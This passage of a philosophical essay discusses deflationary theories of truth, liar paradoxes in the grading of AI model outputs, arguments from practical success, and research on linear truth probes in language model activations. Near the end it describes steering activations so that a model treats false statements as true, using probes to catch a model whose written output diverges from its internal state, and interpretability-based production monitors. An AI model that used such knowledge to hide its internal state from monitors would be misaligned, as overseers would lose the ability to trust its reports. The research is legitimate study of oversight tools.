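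But the diagnosis is more persuasive than the proposal. Prior's proof uses no principle about truth, so it is natural to doubt a principle about saying, although one could also question the logic or the rule for "for all p". A redundancy theorist has particular reason to like the diagnosis. If M's sentence doesn't say that everything M says is false, then we can't apply disquotation to it, but "It is true that p" can still have the same content as "p" for every p. On this diagnosis, we can't always read off a sentence's content by removing the quotation marks. We already couldn't do so for "I would not make a good clergyman", though for a more ordinary reason.

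### What the remedies cost a deflationist

Tarski's remedy was to divide language into levels. Sentences that don't mention truth belong to the lowest level. "True₁" applies only to these sentences, "true₂" applies to sentences that may contain "true₁", and so on. "Answer 6 is not true" then can't apply to itself, because its "true" belongs to a higher level than the sentences it covers.

Dividing "true" into levels keeps ordinary logic, but English has only one word "true". The levels also poorly suit the purpose that deflationists give the word. Someone who says "Everything the model says is true" wants to cover all of its outputs, but usually doesn't know how many levels they contain. If the speaker picks too low a level, the claim leaves some of them out. Kripke adds that two people can't both succeed in denouncing everything the other says, because at most one of them can be on the higher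 level. Yet the judge graded both accusations in the five-line log without difficulty.

In Kripke's own approach, a statement's level depends on the round in which it gets a truth value, and paradoxical statements never get one. Hartry Field and Dorothy Grover have developed deflationist accounts that also allow such gaps, using a three-valued logic. Gaps avoid the contradiction for "Answer 6 is false", since the sentence can be neither true nor false. But "Answer 6 is not true" is harder. If it has no truth value, it isn't true, and we can hardly avoid saying so. As Gaifman (1992) describes the problem, we seem unable to state this correct conclusion without repeating the faulty sentence or an equivalent one. Kripke accepted a version of this limit. Under his rules, a speaker will never call an ungrounded sentence true, but can't say "It is not true" either.

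A deflationist can instead restrict the equivalence schema by leaving out the instances that cause trouble, as Paul Horwich once proposed. But it is hard to say which instances to leave out. Kripke's examples suggest that a list based on wording won't work, because the instance for "Most of B's answers are false" may or may not cause trouble, depending on what B said about Westphalia. The restriction also makes it odd to say "Answer 6 is not true". As Stephanou argues, anyone who says this asserts the sentence they reject. People who assert something present it as true, so this is incoherent with or without the schema.

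Horwich later treated the liar sentence as he had treated vague sentences. On this view, it is either true or false, but nobody can know which. In *Epistemicism and the Liar*, Asay says the view's main virtue is that it keeps ordinary logic, including the principle that every claim is either true or false. But this ignorance is much stranger than not knowing where a small city ends and a large one begins. If "true" has no hidden nature, it is unclear what we would be ignorant of.

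Dialetheists accept the contradiction and say that the liar is both true and not true. Bradley Armour-Garb and JC Beall have argued that deflationists can and should take this position, which lets them keep every instance of the schema. It fits Beall's view in *Transparent Disquotationalism* (2009) that "true" is a device limited speakers need for generalizations, and that God could describe our world completely without it. If so, a contradiction involving "true" need not mean that there are contradictions about rivers or treaties. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction implies everything, including that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so dialetheists must use a weaker logic that blocks this inference. A grade of "true" would also no longer exclude a grade of "not true", which would be a problem in a report to a regulator.

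The remaining option is to treat the liar sentence as saying nothing. William Kneale argued that if we try to spell out what someone says with "What I am now saying is false", we get "It is false that it is false that it is false…" and never reach a claim. Slater extends this argument to two speakers. If Jones says "What Nixon states is not true" and Nixon says "What Jones states is true", at least one of them has made no identifiable statement, and the other is talking about a fiction.

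This suits deflationists well, since they think "What he says is true" gets its content from what he says, and here he says nothing. It also keeps ordinary logic. But Bacon argues that people who hold such views can't state them. Let S be the sentence "No utterance of S says anything true". The reasoning used to show that the liar says nothing also shows that no utterance of S says anything, so no utterance of S says anything true. But this conclusion repeats S, so by the theory it says nothing, even though we have just proved it.

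Glanzberg (2018) argues that strengthened paradoxes of this kind make minimalism untenable. He compares truth with sets. Set theory has paradoxes too, but it describes a domain of objects, whereas minimalists say the theory of truth isn't really about anything. This is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks the schema is a complete theory of truth, because every remedy adds something to it. But it isn't clear that the addition has to be an account of the nature of truth. Prior's theorem produces much the same trouble with saying, fearing and hoping, and a correspondence theorist has to deal with that as well.

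### Rules for the judge

An audit can avoid most of these problems without choosing a theory of truth if the auditor numbers every entry, including the verdicts, and lets each verdict refer only to entries with lower numbers. "Everything B says is false" becomes "Everything B says in entries 1 to 40 is false". No verdict can then refer to itself, either directly or through another judge's verdict. This rule borrows Tarski's idea of levels but applies it to entries, so the audit needs only one word "true". If model B disputes a verdict, its complaint gets a new number, and a judge can grade it in a later entry.

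The rule applies to the judges but not to the models under audit, which can still write "Everything I say is true". The auditor can grade their outputs in rounds and mark whatever is left over as "unresolved". Like "unverified", this label describes the outcome of the grading and doesn't commit the auditor to a third truth value.

A model might write "The judge will not grade this answer 'true'". The answer is false if the judge grades it "true", and true if the judge gives it any other grade. The judge therefore can't grade it correctly, but there is no contradiction, because a grade is someone's decision and can be wrong. If the first judge marks the answer "unresolved", a second judge who sees that grade can correctly grade the answer "true".

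The auditor should also leave statements about truth out of the accuracy rate, even the grounded ones. A model that gets three of four factual answers right scores 75%. If its first answer was right and it then writes "My first answer is true" six times, it has made nine true statements out of ten, and its score rises to 90%.

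## Whether truth explains anything: successful action and truth signals inside models

Deflationists accept that "true" is useful for stating general claims, but most deny that being true explains anything. This denial would be hard to maintain if truth explained why people who rely on a model get what they want, or if researchers could detect truth inside the model.

### The argument from success

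Suppose Nora asks a model where the station is in a town she doesn't know. The model answers that it is at the north end of Mill Street. She walks north and catches her train. We would naturally say that she succeeded because she believed the answer and it was true. If the station had been at the south end, she would have walked the wrong way.

Hilary Putnam turned explanations like this into an argument in 1978. His version is about people's beliefs and goals in general. For users of a model, it becomes:

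1. Users who follow a model's directions tend to get where they want to go if the directions are true.
2. Most of the model's directions are true.
3. Therefore users who follow the model's directions tend to get where they want to go.

The first line looks like a law of nature. It covers directions that no model has given yet, and it implies that Nora would also have arrived if the station had been somewhere else and the model had correctly told her where. Putnam concluded that there must be more to truth than its logic, which the equivalence schema captures.

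The standard deflationist reply starts with the single case:

Nora believed that the station was at the north end of Mill Street, and the station was at the north end of Mill Street.

This doesn't contain "true", but it explains her arrival just as well. Her belief explains why she walked north, and the position of the station explains why walking north worked. The reply then treats the general claim as a summary of such cases:

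If a user believes the station is at the north end of Mill Street, and it is, she will get there; if she believes it is at the south end, and it is, she will get there; and so on.

"True" saves us from having to finish the list. On this view, buildings and streets do all the explaining, and the word only generalises.

### Objections to the standard reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that Nic Damnjanovic made in 2005. If metal objects conduct electricity, we normally accept that being metal explains why a spoon conducts it, and not that "metal" only summarises facts about spoons, coins and wires. So if true beliefs tend to lead to success, being true should explain success in the same way.

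A deflationist could answer that metals share an underlying structure and true directions don't, but whether truths have an underlying nature is what the two sides disagree about. Damnjanovic suggested that deflationists could instead accept that truth explains things and deny that this makes it a substantial property. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's account of explanation allows for this. When boiling water cracks a flask, a few particular molecules crack it, but the boiling still explains the crack because it ensured that some molecules or other would do so. Similarly, the truth of Nora's belief ensured that some fact about the town would make her walk succeed, and that fact was the position of the station. A deflationist who accepts this can keep the thin property view but has to give up the claim that truth explains nothing.

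Philip Kitcher objected that the standard reply explains individual successes but not the pattern. In his example, Ophelia has a map of Elsinore and almost always gets where she wants to go. Wrenn notes in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* that explaining each walk separately may be like explaining a population's ratio of males to females by explaining why each male is male and each female is female.

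Kitcher thinks we need to explain why the route Ophelia chooses because of her map is also the one that gets her to her destination. His explanation is that causal relations connect the elements of the map to places in the town. A correspondence theorist who thinks truth consists partly in such relations can use this explanation, but a deflationist can't.

Wrenn replies that these relations determine what the map is about, but that this isn't enough to make it accurate. If someone rearranged the town, the map would keep its causal history, but Ophelia would get lost following it. The relations aren't necessary for her success either. Wrenn imagines that Ophelia has memorised the map, lightning destroys the part of her brain that stores it, and an exact duplicate forms in its place by chance. The duplicate has no history connecting it to Elsinore, but it guides her just as well.

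Wrenn thinks the explanation should come from the philosophy of mind. Part of what makes a state a *belief* that the chapel is by the brook is that it leads to actions that would succeed if the chapel is by the brook. Natural selection might also explain this link between belief and successful action, since animals whose beliefs mislead them tend to leave fewer descendants. Neither explanation includes a claim about the nature of truth.

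This answers Kitcher about Ophelia's walks, but the map's history still matters if we want to know why the map is accurate and whether the next edition will be. If surveyors measured the town, they can measure it again after the chapel moves. The duplicate made by lightning is accurate only by luck. A deflationist can accept this explanation too, because it is about surveyors and chapels rather than truth.

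### The wrong box

Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, raises a problem about luck. Three contestants on a game show each watch the host put a cheque for a million pounds into box X. They all choose box X because they believe the cheque is there:

| Contestant | Where the cheque is | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alison | Box X | She wins the money |
| Bryan | Box Y, because someone secretly moved it | He wins nothing |
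| Callum | Box Y, because someone secretly moved it | A billionaire in the audience, who loves box X, gives him a million pounds |

The standard reply gives the same explanation for Alison's success, which is no surprise, and Callum's, which is a coincidence. Each believed that choosing box X would make them rich, and it did. Gamester argues that the reply must therefore leave something out, and that opponents of deflationism can easily supply it by saying that Alison's belief about where the cheque was is true and Callum's is false.

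A deflationist will want to explain Alison's success by saying that the cheque was where she thought it was. According to Gamester, deflationists can't use this explanation, because they deny that a match between a belief and the world explains anything.

Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, replies that they can. "Her belief was true" might refer to what Alison believed, that the cheque was in box X. Or it might refer to her state of mind, and mean that for some p, the state was a belief that p, and p. The second reading is more general, and Wrenn connects it to success in three steps:

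1. For all p, a belief that p disposes a person to act as if p.
2. To act as if p is to do things that would ordinarily succeed if p.
3. So for all p, if someone acts on a belief that p, and p, they will ordinarily succeed.

The third line contains a propositional quantifier but not the word "true". Wrenn regards it as a real law that explains its instances, not as an abbreviation for a list of them. The law also covers what would have happened if Alison had seen the cheque go into box Y and it had stayed there. On this account, Alison's success is an instance of the law and Callum's isn't, because no law connects false beliefs with success.

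This reply has a gap. Callum also had the true belief that choosing box X would make him rich, and he acted on it, so his success does count as an instance of the law as Wrenn states it. But Gamester's own principle, that actions resulting from true beliefs tend to succeed, has the same gap. Both sides need to require that all the beliefs behind the action be true. A deflationist can write this as "for all p, if the action rests on a belief that p, then p".

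After this repair, both sides state the same law in different words. They still disagree about whether it holds because of the nature of truth or, as Wrenn thinks, because of the nature of belief. Wrenn's reply seems enough to answer the argument from success, but only for deflationists who accept propositional quantifiers as a basic device. Horwich avoids them, so he can't use it.

Someone can also have a true belief and still succeed by luck. Suppose a fourth contestant missed the start of the show, tossed a coin, and convinced herself that the cheque was in box X, where it was. Her belief was true, but most people would call her win lucky. Gamester could answer that she was lucky to have a true belief, but not lucky to win once she had it. Nora would care about this kind of luck too, because she may want to ask the model for directions again tomorrow.

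### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token of the text. A truth probe is a classifier that uses these activations to sort true statements from false ones. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They collect statements and label each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
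2. They run each statement through the model and record the activation at one layer, usually for the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. They train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
4. They test the classifier on new statements.

The classifier is usually a version of this formula:

probability of "true" = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

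Here *h* is the statement's activation, *μ* is the average activation over the training statements, and *w* is a list of weights the classifier learns. The dot means we multiply *w* and *h* − *μ* entry by entry and add the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with *h* − *μ* = (1.5, 1) and *w* = (2, −1). The sum would be 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe would give the statement an 88% probability of being true. Researchers call *w* a truth direction. We can picture it as an arrow in the space of possible activations, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability.

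In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that true and false statements formed separate clusters in the activations of Llama models, and that a probe trained on one topic often worked on others. By shifting activations along the probe's direction, they could make a model treat false statements as true. But they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and warned that they could not separate truth from related features such as being widely believed. Almost everyone who has heard of Paris believes it is in France, for example, so a probe that detected popular opinion would have done as well on such statements.

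### Where the probes fail

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested how far such probes generalise. They used four models with between two and nine billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from the Gemma family. They trained a separate probe at every layer for each of nine kinds of statement:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France |
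| One fact, negated | The city of Paris is not in Australia |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| Counting, two countries at once | As above, with six cities and a number for each country |
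| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Each task had between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them false. The false sums were off by at most 10, so that the errors weren't obvious. Poulis and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe gets every comparison backwards.

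The main results are for a Llama model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A probe trained on single facts was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probe scored close to 0 on the negated statements. It rated "The city of Paris is not in France" above "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

A probe would behave like this if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. This is as good as detecting truth for statements without "not", but adding "not" reverses a statement's truth without changing the pairing. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along a direction that reverses under negation. At layer 7 it was about 38%, compared with about 10% for a direction that works with and without "not". The two shares were equal at layer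 12, and by layer 16 the second was larger. In the middle layers, the probe trained on single facts also worked on negated ones.

The probes did worse when checking a statement took several steps. At layer 25, a probe trained on pairs of cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, but a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. So the activations contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but the first probe didn't detect it. The drop began with lists of three cities, where the model may have to count instead of checking each city separately, as it can with two. Probes for arithmetic also did much worse with more than one operation, and a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

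The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Adding the question did help a probe trained on sums with two operations, which scored 0.96 on the simple facts after a weak result without it.

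The models may still have a single signal for truth despite these failures. Poulis and colleagues looked only for linear patterns at the last token, and their harder statements were also longer. They also didn't check what the models would have answered. If a small model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) without writing down the steps, there may be nothing in its activations for a probe to find. Larger models and models that reason step by step may give different results.

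*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found the same reversal by a different method. This one takes pairs of statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and looks for the direction along which their activations differ most. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a direction found from statements without "not" scored 0.981 on new statements of that kind and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction found from both kinds scored 0.954 on negated statements. The reversal appeared at layer 14, about halfway through the model, so it isn't always confined to the earliest layers.

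Vicidomini also found that the signal was weaker for facts the model didn't know. A single direction scored 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce, but 0.792 on a set of more obscure facts, of which it could reproduce only about a third.

Vicidomini proves that the method finds the same line whichever statement in each pair we call true. Someone then has to decide which end of the line to label "true", which requires knowing at least one fact about the world, such as that the Sun is a star.

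### What a perfect probe would show

Suppose researchers fixed all these problems and built a probe that correctly classified every statement anyone tried, including negated statements and those that take many steps to check.

Even then, labelling the training statements would not have required a separate test for truth, just as grading the log didn't. The labels follow the rule that, for all p, a statement that p gets a 1 if p and a 0 if not p. The probe's success could be described the same way: for all p, when the model reads a statement that p, its activation lies on the "true" side if and only if p.

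This result might still worry a deflationist. Deflationists say that truths about rivers and truths about sums have no underlying nature in common. Yet the probe would have detected a single measurable state that the model enters for all of them, and the probe would work on subjects absent from its training data. As Gamester points out, good generalisations usually indicate that a property explains something. And if shifting the activations changed what the model did, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the state would have effects of its own.

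But the state belongs to the model, not to the claims. The Danube flowed into the Black Sea long before any model was trained on that fact. If a perfect examiner ticked every right answer, in history and mathematics alike, a machine could detect the ticks by their shared ink, but this wouldn't give the right answers a common nature.

We can also change the world without changing the model. Suppose Australia moved its capital to Melbourne tonight. Tomorrow "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would be false, but the model would process the sentence exactly as it does today, and the probe would still classify it as true. So the probe can't be detecting truth itself. Wrenn makes a similar point with two Ophelias who are exactly alike inside but live in differently arranged towns. Only one of them has an accurate mental map of her town, but the two maps have the same causal powers.

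This argument doesn't work for sums, because 37 + 15 couldn't equal anything but 52. But a model trained on wrong sums would presumably enter the "true" state when it read the wrong answers.

So the probe would most likely be detecting something like belief, a state in which the model treats a claim as so. Vicidomini's weaker results for unfamiliar facts fit this interpretation, though they don't prove it. Deflationists can accept that belief has a nature, and Wrenn's reply to Gamester depends on it. If such a state were almost always accurate, the probe would be very useful for another kind of indirect audit.

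Such a close match between the model's state and the facts needs an explanation, and a critic could still insist that correspondence provides one. But "the state corresponds to the facts" only restates the match, unless the critic adds how the correspondence came about. For the Danube, the explanation would be that surveyors measured the river, their maps informed the text that the model learned from, and that text shaped the model's activations. A deflationist can give this whole explanation. A deflationist would only have to give up the claim that no instrument could ever sort truths from falsehoods across many subjects, which deflationism never needed.

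### Correction by the facts

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) develops this kind of explanation into a general account of why models get some things right and others wrong. The paper allows that the word "true" may have only a thin, generalising role, and sets out to explain how facts can affect what a system says.

Reynolds applies the account to an "arrangement", his term for a model together with the records, tools, sensors and reviewers available to it for a particular task. An output is answerable to the facts if a mismatch between them can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws. The arrangement has corrective control only if it can detect and repair new mismatches. To do this, it must receive evidence about the facts, have a check that is independent enough of the original answer, be able to trace the error to its source, and make revisions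 that improve the output.

One of his examples is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If it comes from a calibrated instrument, the instrument's logs, tests against known standards, or later measurements can reveal an error. A model with no access to the sample might write the same sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence has the same meaning and truth conditions in both cases, but the amount of lead in the sample could have affected the figure only in the first.

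A model that has only its training text can still benefit from corrections that people made before it was trained. If historians corrected a date and the training data includes the correction, the model may give the right date. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It explains why the model is right today that Canberra is Australia's capital, and why it would keep saying so even if the capital moved. A model that searched the web and used what it found would have live answerability, because its next answer could reflect the change.

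The account predicts that a tool will help only with tasks that need the information it provides. Looking things up should help most when the model lacks a record, and checking its own answers against each other should help most when they are inconsistent. Training on people's preferences should make a model more pleasant to talk to before it makes the model more answerable. Reynolds says that if every tool helped equally with every task, this would count against the account. He hasn't tested these predictions, and some of them would also follow from the simpler idea that a model does better when it has relevant information. He therefore proposes a harder test, in which the account must predict the results of new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler idea does.

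None of this requires a theory of what truth is, and Reynolds also leaves the correspondence theory open. But this account does explain what was missing when the contestant tossed a coin. She was right about where the cheque was, but she would have believed the same thing if it had been in the other box.

A truth probe reads only the model's activations, so it gives an auditor no new information about the world outside the model. If the model learned the wrong date for the Peace of Westphalia, the probe will probably classify that date as true. The probe could be more useful for catching a model that writes one thing while its activations indicate another, because an auditor could notice the mismatch without looking up the facts.

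In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production. These tools do more than sort statements into true and false, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
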